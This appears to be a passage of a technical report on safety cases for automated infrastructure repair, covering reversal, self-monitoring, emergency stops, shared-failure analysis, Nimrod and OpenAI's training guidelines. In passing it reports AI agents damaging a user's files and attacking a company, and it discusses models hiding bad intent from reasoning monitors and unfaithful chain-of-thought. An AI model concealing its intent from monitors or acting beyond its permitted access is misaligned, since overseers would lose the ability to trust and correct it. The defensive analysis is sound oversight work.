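| Half the time to notice | 5 | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 15 min | 5.6 h |
| Half the time to undo each | 10 | 1 h 15 min | 3 h 15 min | 16.3 h |
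| Twenty an hour, the draft's maximum | 40 | 10 h | 12 h | 240 h |

Detecting the fault sooner helps most, because the total grows with the square of the detection time. A lower rate limit helps too, but it delays warranted repairs on a busy day. Owners who want everything restored within three hours could lower the limit to two actions an hour, or keep it at five and detect faults within 80 minutes.

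The arithmetic assumes that the software stops as soon as someone notices the fault. If it keeps taking five actions an hour while an engineer undoes four, the backlog grows by one every hour. The first step must therefore be to stop the software. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a "Red Button", a set of emergency controls that lets Google's engineers pause every agent action in progress and block new ones.

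Manual reversal is impractical at the scale of a whole network. If a faulty update causes the agents on 1,000 routers to each make five wrong repairs an hour, they will make 10,000 in two hours. Reversing these by hand at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one engineer. A script could reverse them far faster, but it would also be a bulk change, so it would need limits and a trial on a few routers first. Someone would also have to separate the wrong repairs from any warranted ones made in the same two hours.

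The restart example builds up a much smaller backlog. A wrong restart normally ends by itself after three minutes, and the hard stops prevent a second restart while any server is missing. If a server does not return, the backlog is that one server, which an engineer has to rebuild.

### When later changes get in the way

Returning to an earlier version also removes everything engineers have added since. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). Suppose a team releases ten changes a day and discovers after two days that the first change was faulty. Restoring the version from before that change also removes the 19 later ones, and one of these may have closed a security hole.

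Google expects the problem to grow because AI writes code faster than people do. The paper mentions organisations that aim to make four times as many changes. At that rate, the rollback in the example would remove 79 other changes.

The paper proposes two alternatives. The first is to turn off only the faulty part, using feature flags (switches built into a program) or settings that a running program can read at any time. This is fast and leaves the other changes in place, but it works only if somebody built the switch before the fault appeared. The older code that takes over must also still work, which is doubtful if nobody has run it for months.

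The second alternative is to "fix forward", where AI writes and installs a small patch for the fault and leaves everything else in place. This report calls that compensation. The patch is new code, written in a hurry, for a fault that engineers may not yet understand. The paper presents fixing forward as something Google's engineers must adopt and gives no results. It also requires the AI that writes code to be separate from the AI that tests it, and that separation seems most important for an emergency patch.

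Saved settings have the same weakness. Under the Internet-Draft, the software keeps each captured state for at least a year by default so that an operator can restore it by hand. If a colleague changed the same part of the configuration in the meantime, restoring the old copy erases that change. The software can avoid much of this by restoring only the value it changed, and only if the value it set is still there. In the routing example, it would write back 10 if it found 1,000, and call an engineer if it found 500.

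### Why reversibility is not enough

Easy reversal reduces the harm of a wrong action and so lowers the precision the trigger needs, but a reversible action may still need further argument. *Autonomic Security*, the blog post that favours automatic blocking, comes close to treating reversibility as sufficient. The Internet-Draft treats reversibility and risk as separate questions. It rates a change of routing cost as high risk, although software can restore the old cost exactly, so by default a person has to approve the change.

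One objection is that harm can occur before the reversal. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers still faced about 30 hours of disruption. A hospital can reconnect a wrongly isolated computer in seconds once someone notices, but by then a patient's condition may have worsened unseen. Restarting a third server is as easy to reverse as restarting the first, but it stops the cluster.

The other objection is that the procedure may not work when someone needs it. The break-even rule from the discussion of false positives can include this risk. Let *s* be the chance that the reversal works, *H* the harm done before it takes effect, and *L* the harm if it fails. The harm of an unwarranted action is then

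*W* = *s* × *H* + (1 − *s*) × *L*.

Suppose *H* is 2 hours of lost work, *L* is 400 hours, and a warranted action saves 20 hours. If the reversal always works, the trigger needs a precision of 9% for the action to be worthwhile. The required precision rises to 23% if the reversal works 99% of the time, and to 68% if it works 90% of the time. Owners who assume that their backups always work could therefore accept a trigger whose precision is far too low.

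A value for *s* is believable only if it comes from a rehearsal. The rehearsal has to use the real backup and a login that does not depend on the system under repair, and someone other than the procedure's author should carry it out and time it. In the restart example, the owners could permanently disable one server in a practice cluster and time an engineer replacing it while the other four keep running. They would have to repeat the test after any change to the cluster or its backups. Actions that remain irreversible have no reversal to rehearse, which is a strong reason to keep requiring a person's approval for them.

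## Self-monitoring

The harm from a faulty run of actions grows quickly while the fault goes unnoticed, so a safety case has to explain how the automation detects failures. Self-monitoring has to check separately whether the last action worked, whether the automation itself is working properly, and whether conditions still match those assumed in the safety case.

In the restart example, the software may restart a server correctly and then crash a minute later, leaving the cluster unmonitored. Someone may also have enlarged the cluster to seven servers last week without anyone checking the limits for that size, and the software may still run without errors. A count of successful restarts would not reveal either problem.

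### Did the action work?

Smith and Pai require the software to rerun its fault detector on new readings after every repair, with the usual 300-second suppression of repeated alarms switched off. If the detector shows no improvement, the software undoes the repair and calls a person.

The draft lets implementers decide when to run the check. Checking one second after a routing change could undo a good repair before traffic has moved, but waiting an hour would leave a bad repair in place for that long. In *Operations Automation*, the software calls an engineer if a reset BGP session has not returned within three minutes. Google's AI Operator also waits for a predefined period, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give its length. A team could use its own records to set the wait, for instance by making it long enough for 99% of successful repairs to take effect.

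The draft's rules on retries are hard to reconcile. By default, the software may retry three times before it calls a person. But it must call a person after any repair that brings no improvement. It may then repeat that repair only if a person allows it or the fault clears and returns. The rules are compatible if the three retries cover only commands that never took effect, such as one that timed out.

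Google's control system, Actus, polls the infrastructure to see whether an operation succeeded, while AI Operator separately waits to see whether the alert clears. An operation can succeed without clearing the alert, and even a cleared alert doesn't always mean that the service has recovered.

Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which an alarm could clear while the fault remains. A new release of a payment service keeps data in a cache that grows without limit. As memory fills, payments slow down, and the checkout program's retries add more traffic. A restart may reduce the delays for a while, but the faulty release is still running. Zhao and colleagues consider the recovery complete only when the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable level.

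Software that checked the payment service three minutes after each restart could log a success every time, even if the fault kept returning later. The owners can catch this by counting repairs per target over a longer period and having an engineer investigate any target that keeps needing the same repair.

The check also can't show that the repair caused the recovery. Suppose 60% of lost sessions return within three minutes by themselves. A reset that did nothing would then appear to succeed 60% of the time. The owners can measure this rate at the observe stage and credit the reset only with the improvement over it.

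### Is the automation healthy?

An agent can check its repairs only while its own parts work. The Internet-Draft recommends five degradation levels, which restrict the agent according to which part has failed.

| Level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything its settings permit, including repairs |
| 1 | Access to the language model | Monitor, detect faults and send alerts |
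| 2 | Channels for notifying people | Monitor, detect faults and keep a log |
| 3 | Permanent storage for the log | Keep a temporary local log |
| 4 | Collection of readings from the device | Shut down safely |

The agent may make repairs only at level 0. Smith and Pai reason that without its language model the agent cannot analyse the fault, without notifications it cannot tell anyone what it did, and without storage it leaves no record.

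This rule is cautious, but it makes repairs depend on all four components working. If each works 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the agent can make repairs about 98% of the time and is unable to for roughly a week a year. The language model is also an external service, so a fault that cuts the device's internet connection disables the agent when the network most needs repair. The owners therefore still need engineers who can make the repair by hand.

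Under a similar rule in the draft, the agent only monitors when it cannot reach a person through any of its configured channels, because nobody could intervene if a repair did harm. However, these channels include syslog, a standard way of sending messages to a log server. A log server can accept a message at 3 a.m. that nobody reads until the morning, so successful delivery is weak evidence that a person is available. In *Operations Automation*, an alert goes to a second engineer if nobody acknowledges it within five minutes. An agent could use the same test and stop making repairs when nobody responds.

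All these responses require the agent to detect its own failure, which crashed software cannot do. The draft recommends a notification whenever the agent stops, but a sudden crash may prevent the agent from sending one. People can then easily assume that the agent has nothing to report.

*Automated error handling at Dropbox* (Nagy and Bublis, 2017), the announcement of a conference talk, describes thousands of database servers, at least one of which needed replacing every day because of a hardware error. Dropbox did not alert its on-call engineers to these failures, but did alert them when the automation was not working properly.

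In a large fleet, inactivity can reveal that the automation has stopped. Suppose each server hangs once a year on average, independently of the others. A company with 1,000 servers expects about eight hangs in three days, and the chance of having none is about one in 3,700. If the automation reports no hangs for three days, it has probably stopped or lost its data. The owners of a single five-server cluster expect a hang only about every ten weeks. Even if their automation works perfectly, there is a 96% chance that it will report no hangs in three days, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence of a failure.

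A small cluster needs a heartbeat, a regular message from the software to a separate program that raises an alarm when the messages stop. The software should send the heartbeat only after it finishes a full round of checks. Bilal and colleagues point out that an agent may never finish if it can keep producing empty or repeated plans without using up a budget or triggering a stopping rule. A heartbeat sent on a timer could continue throughout such a loop.

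A heartbeat doesn't show that the software would recognise a hung server. The owners can test this by simulating a hang on a practice server every day and checking that the software selects the right repair.

### Are conditions still those the safety case assumed?

The handbook's *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* requires a review every quarter, in which the owners compare each unsupervised action and its hard stops with recent incidents. They also have to review the register when a new type of device joins the network. But a change made the day after a quarterly review could go unnoticed for three months, so the owners should turn as many assumptions as possible into automatic checks.

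*Operations Automation* gives two examples of checks that use SuzieQ, an open-source tool that records the state of a network. The first checks every five minutes that all expected BGP sessions are established. The second checks every 15 minutes that the switches agree on the routes to important destinations. Because they run on a schedule, these checks can find a fault that raised no alert.

Smith and Pai recommend that the agent compare its governance document with a cryptographic fingerprint of the last approved version and log a warning if someone has altered it. The agent does this when it starts, so it would miss a change made while it is running. A warning also doesn't stop the agent from making repairs under the altered rules.

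Google reassesses conditions at every request. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it checks deployments in progress, active incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget (the amount of unreliability a service's owners accept over a period). If Actus detects a high risk score or an abnormal state in the live system, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. The downgrade applies only to that request, and demoting the whole action class after an incident is a separate decision.

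A large outage could raise the risk score of many requests at once and send them to engineers who are already busy. If an engineer takes 30 seconds over each of 200 requests, the last approval comes after 100 minutes, and by then the repair may no longer be appropriate. The control system should therefore let old requests expire and repeat its checks after each approval. The paper gives neither the risk threshold nor the number of requests that Actus has downgraded.

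The agent can also become less reliable while the infrastructure stays the same, for example after an update to its language model. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. A drop in test scores can alert the owners before the agent makes more mistakes in the live system.

### Stopping the automation

Engineers also need a way to stop the agent when its own checks miss a problem. The Internet-Draft requires an emergency stop, which shuts the agent down completely, and a pause, which halts repairs but keeps monitoring and alerts running. A pause suits planned maintenance, when engineers still want to hear about faults. Each control must keep working if the other fails, and both must be independent of the agent's main operation.

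The draft suggests using standard process signals for the emergency stop, such as SIGTERM, a request for a program to terminate. Programs can ignore SIGTERM, and a hung program may never act on it. Engineers therefore also need a method that does not rely on the agent's cooperation, such as revoking the credentials it uses to make changes.

Google can stop its agents at Actus because their changes have to pass through it. The "Red Button" controls can pause or block all agent actions. They can also revoke L3 permissions everywhere. After that, agents can still investigate and propose repairs, but a person has to approve each repair. *Operations Automation* also recommends letting engineers disable a single runbook, which is enough when only one kind of repair is faulty.

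The agents in the Internet-Draft usually run on the network devices. To stop 1,000 agents, an engineer has to reach 1,000 devices, some of which a faulty repair may have cut off. One remedy is to give each agent a permission that expires after a few minutes unless a central service renews it. An agent that loses contact would then stop making repairs, but an outage of the central service would stop repairs on every device.

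Stopping at the wrong moment can also do harm. If the software halts after shutting down a server but before restarting it, the cluster has one fewer working server. The stop procedure should therefore include checking the journal for unfinished actions, and the owners should rehearse the procedure in a practice environment.

### Monitors that fail together

A monitor can miss a failure because it shares a weakness with the automation it watches. In the restart example, a server can pass its health checks before it rejoins the cluster, so software that verifies restarts with those checks may record a success too early.

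Self-monitoring can also miss an error when the action and the check rely on the same record, as in the drift correction in *Auto-Healing Networks*. If the source of truth contains a wrong address, the software installs that address, compares the device with the source of truth and finds no difference. Testing whether traffic reaches its destination could expose the error.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar risk in a service mesh, a layer of programs that carries traffic between services. Operators use the mesh to measure and redirect traffic, so a single fault could both distort the readings and block the repair. Naoru avoided a similar problem at Dropbox by using a server's separate management connection when SSH failed.

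AI agents can also share a model with their monitors. Google uses a language model to grade its agents' reasoning. If the agent and the grader use the same model, they may misread a log in the same way. Google reduces this risk by comparing the final repair with the expert-verified answer using fixed rules.

Separating a monitor from the automation costs money and usually makes the monitor slower. The three main options have different weaknesses, so a team may need all of them.

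| Monitor | Typical delay | Failures it can find | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the automation | Seconds or minutes | A command that failed; a symptom that remains | Its own crash; an error in its readings |
| Separate service | Minutes | Stopped automation; a repair wrongly recorded as successful | Faults in a sensor, network or record that both use |
| Person who reviews samples | Days | A plausible but wrong diagnosis; an outdated assumption | Rare mistakes outside the sample |

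A person reviewing a small sample will often miss a low error rate. Suppose 2% of repairs are wrong and an engineer reviews 20 random repairs a week. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong repair is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 100 repairs it rises to 87%. The engineer must also recognise the mistake, and reviewers who trust the automation too much may overlook it, a risk that *Operations Automation* also notes. The owners can measure how often reviewers miss mistakes by including a few repairs they know to be wrong.

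Customers can notice failures that a company's own sensors miss. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Detectr, a Google system that uses the Gemini language model to detect outages from posts on social media, support requests and forums. It removes irrelevant posts, groups related ones, discards unreliable groups and sends a report to the responsible team. According to the paper, Detectr has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. But customers complain only after a failure affects them, and they would not notice if a cluster lost one of its spare servers.

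### What recorded reasoning can show

AI Operator displays its chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem, and Google stores a trace of every run. An engineer can use the trace to find out that the agent considered the wrong server or overlooked a recent release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that displaying this reasoning and recording every action make each autonomous decision "fully auditable".

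A language model generates its explanation of an action as text, and that text may leave out what led to the action. Experiments have found that a hint planted in a question can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Research up to 2026 has not established how far operators can rely on such explanations, and Google's paper reports no test of how often its agents' stated reasons match the real ones.

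A record of what the agent did is more reliable. Bilal and colleagues define an evidence trace as the sequence

*E* = ((*τ*₁, *y*₁), …, (*τ*ₙ, *y*ₙ)),

where each *τ* is a call to a tool, including its settings, and each *y* is the tool's output. If the control system records the trace, the agent cannot omit a command from it. Reviewers can then compare the explanation with the trace. Suppose the agent wrote that a server's console showed a lockup, but the trace contains no console reading. The explanation is then unsupported, even if the server really had locked up.

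An agent's trace doesn't show why the agent chose an action or whether the action had the intended effect. Gemini CLI moved Anuraag Gupta's files after its command to create their new folder had failed. Vanlightly attributes the damage to a mismatch between the agent's internal picture and reality. A separate program that checked for the folder could have stopped the move, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

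### The entry for the restart example

The owners of the five-server cluster could write the following entry, again with illustrative numbers.

| Question | Signal | If the signal is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the restart work? | Within five minutes, the server answers both monitoring machines and the other four servers confirm that it has rejoined | Call an engineer; make no further restarts |
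| Does the fault keep returning? | The server has needed no more than two restarts in 30 days | Require approval for that server and investigate the cause |
| Is the software running? | A heartbeat reaches a program on a separate network every minute, after a full round of checks | After three missed heartbeats, the program calls an engineer |
| Would the software recognise a fault? | A daily simulated hang on a practice server leads to the correct repair | Suspend unsupervised restarts and call an engineer |
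| Can the software reach a person? | The engineer on duty has acknowledged a test message during this shift | Record proposed restarts without carrying them out; alert a second engineer |
| Have conditions changed? | The cluster's membership, software versions and safety settings match the approved list | Require approval until the owners have reviewed the change |

The first signal includes confirmation from the other servers because the restarted server's own health check may pass too early. If the restart fails, there is no earlier state to restore, so the engineer follows the procedure for replacing a server.

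Without the heartbeat, a crash of the software might go unnoticed for days. Suppose the software crashes on Friday evening and a server hangs on Sunday. The engineers assume that the software is handling such faults, but it neither restarts the server nor calls anyone, so the cluster has one fewer spare server until somebody happens to look. With the heartbeat, an engineer learns of the crash within a few minutes. Until the software is running again, the monitoring machines should send their alarms directly to the engineer on duty.

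The program that receives the heartbeats can crash too. The owners could have it send a short message at the start of every shift and make the engineer on duty responsible for reporting a missing one.

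## Whether the five answers make a sound safety argument

The owners in the restart example have to approve or refuse unsupervised restarts as a whole. They therefore need to combine the five entries into one case and check that the conclusion follows, even if each entry looks convincing by itself.

### The complete case

The owners might sign the case below. Every figure in it, including the test results, is illustrative. The case covers all 200 of the company's clusters because the same trigger, operation and limits apply to each.

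| Part | What the owners state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software may restart one hung server in any of the 200 five-server clusters without prior approval. The risk is acceptable if the software alone never takes a cluster below four working servers, and if clusters spend less time short of a server than when engineers did the restarts | The entries below |
| Operating conditions | Five members, approved software versions, no maintenance in progress; every restart goes through the gateway, whoever requests it | Automatic comparison with the approved list |
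| Trigger condition | Two monitoring machines each record six missed health checks; the console is unresponsive or reports a soft lockup; the other four servers are working; every reading is less than 30 seconds old | Engineers replayed the records of 60 past hangs, and the trigger fired in 57 |
| False positives | Precision of 85%, against a break-even of 5%; one wrong firing in about 2,300 server-days | Twelve weeks at the observe stage, with 240 firings, of which engineers judged 204 warranted |
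| Worst-case impact | One restart at a time in a cluster, two clusters at a time, two restarts per server per day; at worst, two clusters have four working servers each | Tests with simultaneous requests, an old count, an unreadable log and two copies of the gateway |
| Reversal procedure | Nobody can undo a restart; if the server does not return, an engineer replaces it within two hours | Three rehearsals in a practice cluster, the longest taking 95 minutes |
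| Self-monitoring | The other four servers confirm that the restarted one has rejoined; a separate program calls an engineer after three missed heartbeats | Engineers stopped the software ten times, and the call always came within four minutes |
| Known gaps | Nobody has tested a count of working servers that is recent but false, or studied how other services would cope if a cluster stopped | None |
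| Owner and expiry | The head of the storage team owns the case, and an engineer from another team has reviewed it; approval lapses after six months, or earlier if the trigger, the gateway or the cluster size changes | Two signatures and a date |

### Five premises

The case relies on five premises:

1. The software seldom restarts a server that doesn't need it.
2. One wrong restart does limited harm.
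3. The total harm stays within a known bound, however often the trigger is wrong.
4. Somebody can undo or repair the harm.
5. The software or a person notices a failure in time.

These premises don't yet imply that the risk is acceptable, because they don't quantify "seldom", "limited" and "in time". The claim also has to define "acceptable". In the York guidance on autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues require the case to define "sufficiently safe" explicitly and to argue separately that the definition is acceptable. They also warn against relying on a direct comparison with a human-operated system, since the public may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous one. The owners' second criterion is such a comparison, and customers may be less forgiving of a mistake by software than of the same mistake by an engineer.

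The first two premises support that second criterion. Based on the figures from the observe stage, the 204 warranted restarts would have saved 57 minutes each, about 194 hours in total, while the 36 wrong ones would have lost less than two hours. But the first criterion, that the software never takes a cluster below four working servers, depends almost entirely on the third premise.

Some premises can compensate for others.

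| Weak premise | What can compensate | What cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom wrong | Low harm per action; at three minutes per mistake, even a precision of 17% is enough | Fast reversal, if most of the harm happens immediately |
| Limited harm | Very high precision, if the mistakes are independent and no single one is intolerable | A rate limit, if one action can do all the damage |
| Bounded total | None of the other four | Precision measured on separate mistakes |
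| Reversible harm | Low harm, or a delay before the action takes effect | Fast detection after the harm is done |
| Failure noticed in time | A cap that holds until a person lifts it, or a reversal that starts by itself | A rate limit alone, because the harm keeps growing |

The other premises cannot make up for the lack of a bound, because they describe ordinary conditions, in which mistakes come one at a time. An engineer who notices after a minute that 200 clusters have stopped is too late to prevent the outage.

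A strong bound on total harm can almost justify an action by itself. If the worst total harm is tolerable, the action is safe even if its trigger is always wrong, though the action would then be useless. Owners with limited time should therefore test the bound first.

### One false reading

Suppose two of the five servers lose contact with the cluster while their programs keep running. They still answer health checks, so the monitoring system lists all five as working. The other three now do all the work, and one becomes so busy that it misses its health checks and its console stops responding.

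The trigger requires the other four servers to be working. The software finds four working servers on the list and requests a restart. The gateway applies its limit using the same list, so it allows the request. In fact only three servers are working, and the restart reduces them to two, which stops the cluster.

In the owners' case, the other four servers then have to confirm that the restarted one has rejoined. They can't, so an engineer gets a call within five minutes of the restart, but by then the cluster is already down. A team in a hurry might implement this confirmation by rereading the list. The restarted server would answer its health checks, the list would contain five servers again, and the software would record a success.

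All five premises fail together here. The fault that makes the list false also overloads the busy server, which makes the software more likely to fire wrongly. The restart does serious harm because the cluster has no spare left, and the limit does not prevent it. The software records a success, so it alerts nobody, and the repair starts only when someone outside the automation notices the outage. Heartbeats keep arriving throughout because the software is working as designed.

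The owners can't multiply the failure rates of the trigger, the limit and the later check if all three use the same reading, just as they couldn't for two checks that share a sensor. If each misses one in 100 dangerous restarts, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three miss the same restart. That would be right if they failed independently, but with the same reading they would all miss one in 100.

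The owners can look for shared causes by listing the sources of information and what relies on each.

| Source | What relies on it |
|---|---|
| List of working servers | The trigger's hard stop, the gateway's limit and, with the shortcut, the check after the restart |
| Clock | The age of readings, the daily limit, the wait before the check and the heartbeat alarm |
| Gateway's log | The limits on restarts per day and on clusters at one time |
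| Engineer on duty | Every alarm and the replacement of a failed server |

Clock faults are easy to overlook. If the clock stops, old readings never expire, and if it jumps forward by a day, each server gets a new allowance of restarts.

To fix the problem in the first row, the gateway could query the cluster's leader, the server that coordinates the others, for the number of servers taking part. It should block the restart if it gets no response. The trigger can keep using the list from monitoring. A dangerous restart would then require two false readings from different sources. The owners should make and test this change before they sign, because the untested count in the "Known gaps" row could invalidate the one premise that nothing else compensates for.

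This search is standard practice in safety engineering. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the established principles still apply to autonomous systems, including the need to find and remove single points of failure. The York guidance calls for an analysis of common causes at every level of the design. The five headings alone don't require one, so a team could give five good answers without noticing that they all depend on the same list.

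### Goal structuring notation

According to the paper *Safety Case Development*, the volume of detailed analysis in a long document can obscure the main argument, and linear text shows poorly how its parts relate. Goal structuring notation (GSN) presents the argument as a diagram instead. Rectangles contain claims, called goals, and parallelograms contain the strategies for dividing a claim into smaller ones. Circles contain the evidence, and shapes at the side contain the context in which a claim holds.

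In the restart example, the top goal would be the claim about unsupervised restarts. A strategy would divide it into the five premises, and each premise would lead to at least one circle for evidence, such as the report on the gateway tests. The York guidance also uses black squares to mark any claim or input that needs its own argument for confidence.

A diagram makes a missing step easy to see, because a rectangle with nothing beneath it has no support. But if the owners draw five branches with five separate circles, the premises can misleadingly look independent. The shared list appears only if somebody adds it and connects it to every claim that relies on it.

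Haddon-Cave, the judge who had led an inquiry into a military air crash, gave two further warnings in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). A GSN diagram starts from the goal of showing that something is safe, so the desired answer can end up shaping the argument. He had also seen diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives false comfort. For one action class, the table of entries and a small diagram of shared dependencies are probably enough.

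### The York guidance and what the short form omits

The York guidance, SACE, uses GSN throughout and divides the work into eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, specify how the system will stay safe, derive requirements, justify the design, analyse failures, prepare for operation outside the context and verify the result. Version 1.1 (July 2026) mainly revises the verification stage.

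The short form has no counterpart to the second stage, the systematic search for hazards. Its five headings cover the consequences of an action only once somebody has thought of them. Hawkins and colleagues instead take each decision the system makes and list the combinations of the real state of the world and the system's estimate of that state. Here are four rows of the table their method might produce for a silent server.

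| Real state | State according to the readings | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hung, other four working | The same | Restart | The server returns in three minutes |
| Server hung, other four working | Two others down | Call an engineer | The cluster has one spare fewer for about an hour |
| Server busy, two others out of the cluster | The same | Call an engineer | The software does no harm |
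| Server busy, two others out of the cluster | Server hung, other four working | Restart | The cluster stops |

The last row is the case of the false list, which the owners would have found before any test. In the guidance, a hazardous scenario consists of what the system is doing, the real state and the decision, while the system's belief is only a possible cause. The hazard in the last row is therefore the same whatever made the list false.

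The second row covers harm from not acting. The short form has no heading for this harm, which appears only in the break-even calculation. Hawkins and colleagues treat it as a hazard in its own right. One of their examples is an insulin pump that correctly detects a rise in blood sugar but leaves the dose unchanged.

For the design itself, they suggest a HAZOP, a study in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "part of" to each component and ask what could go wrong. They add two guidewords for autonomous systems, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second fits the false count well, because a simple plausibility check would reject a report of nine working servers in a cluster of five, but a report of five looks normal.

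The guidance is also more thorough about recognising when a system has left its approved conditions. Often the system can't measure a condition directly and needs a substitute. In one example, a car has a rainfall limit, and its developers use the automatic wipers switching to rapid as the signal. The wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit, so this substitute errs on the safe side, unlike a health check used as a substitute for membership of the cluster, which errs on the dangerous side.

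Even the full guidance covers only one system at a time. It considers how that system interacts with others, but not the additional problems that arise when several autonomous systems work together. Suppose an autoscaler replaces any server that doesn't respond for two minutes, but a restart takes three. The autoscaler would delete every server that the repair software was restarting, even though each program stayed within its own limits. To find such conflicts, the owners need a list of every program that can change the cluster and the conditions under which each acts.

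The five headings don't cover attackers either. An attacker who can edit the list of working servers can choose when the hard stop fails, and one who steals the gateway's own credentials can bypass every limit. The owners therefore need a separate security analysis. The table of shared sources is a good starting point, since an attacker gains most from a component that several safeguards depend on.

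### Nimrod and paper safety

Completing every entry in a safety case does not guarantee that anyone has reduced the risk. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers", in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

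In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the manufacturers wrote the case without anyone at the aircraft's home base taking part, and that few people there knew it existed. When officials signed it off, he said, 40% of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The review found that people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

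The owners of the restart software could make both mistakes. After a year of approved restarts without an outage, they would be tempted to treat the case as a formality. They could also list the false count as a known gap and sign the case anyway. To prevent this, they could assign every gap to a named person with a deadline, and refuse approval while any open gap puts the bound on total harm in doubt.

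Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short and to involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because they are about managing risk and should not assume safety. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years On from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, appends the review's list of shortcomings to its guide.

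A one-page case avoids several of those shortcomings, such as excessive length and obscure language. But Haddon-Cave complained of cases that follow the same mechanical format every time and give the answer the customer wants. The one-page format is more prone to this because a template with five headings makes such cases easy to write, particularly for a team with 50 action classes to get through.

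### Leveson and confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, whose work led to the hazard analysis method STPA, objects to the form of the argument. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her concern about confirmation bias, which is that people who have already settled on a conclusion look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore contradicting evidence.

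The illustrative case above has this weakness. Replaying 60 real hangs to see whether the trigger fired was a sensible test, but it was meant to confirm that the software works. Nobody tested what happens when two servers leave the cluster while still answering health checks, because nobody was trying to make the software stop a cluster.

The evidence on how much confirmation bias matters in practice is thin. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. But offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing industries can't isolate the effect of safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

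In a 2014 thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's suggestion that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present it. Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't have the same problem. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. These are practitioners' impressions, and Ladkin's comparison doesn't rule out that every kind of certification has the same bias.

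One of three practical replies is independent review. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence where the risk is higher, up to using a reviewer from another organisation. To avoid adopting the mindset of the people who wrote the case, the reviewer could list every way a restart might stop a cluster before reading it. The most useful result is the items on this list that the case omits.

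Another is to record counter-arguments. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* accepts part of the criticism and argues that a good case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. Under each premise, the owners could write the best objection, their answer and any remaining doubt. For the bound on total harm, the objection is that the count may be wrong, and the answer is that the gateway queries the cluster's leader. The remaining doubt might be that the leader counts a server that has just failed. If an entry has no objection, the reviewer should ask who looked for one.

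The owners can also update the case from live data. McDermid and colleagues include a "Monitor and Update" loop in their framework for autonomous systems. Some people are sceptical of such promises. A speaker on the podcast The Safety of Work calls the phrase "living document" a way of "getting around the fact that it's a document". The restart case has some protection against going out of date, because the software checks the approved conditions automatically and the approval expires. But live data mostly tests the premises about ordinary restarts. It may be years before two servers drop out unnoticed, so the owners have to create that situation in a practice cluster.

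No one has shown that these remedies make operations safer overall. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* still leaves open which research methods could provide evidence of whether safety cases are effective and worth their cost. Owners should therefore value a case for the specific faults it helps them find, such as the shared list, and give little weight to merely having one.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

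The method is also spreading to systems far larger than a server cluster. On 29 September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

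The guidelines' three parts resemble three of the five premises. Alignment training should make harmful actions rare, for instance by penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks. Containment limits what a model can reach, and OpenAI wants developers to test it by having models try to break out. Monitoring should detect misaligned actions, alert a person and automatically pause the affected run. The Indian Express lists tamper-proof records for investigators among the measures, but no procedure for repairing harm outside the training environment.

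OpenAI advises that the automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. Otherwise a model could learn to write reasoning that earns high rewards and hides bad intent. A single training process would then weaken two safeguards, much as the false list did.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. Early on, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. The model's alignment becomes more important as its access grows.

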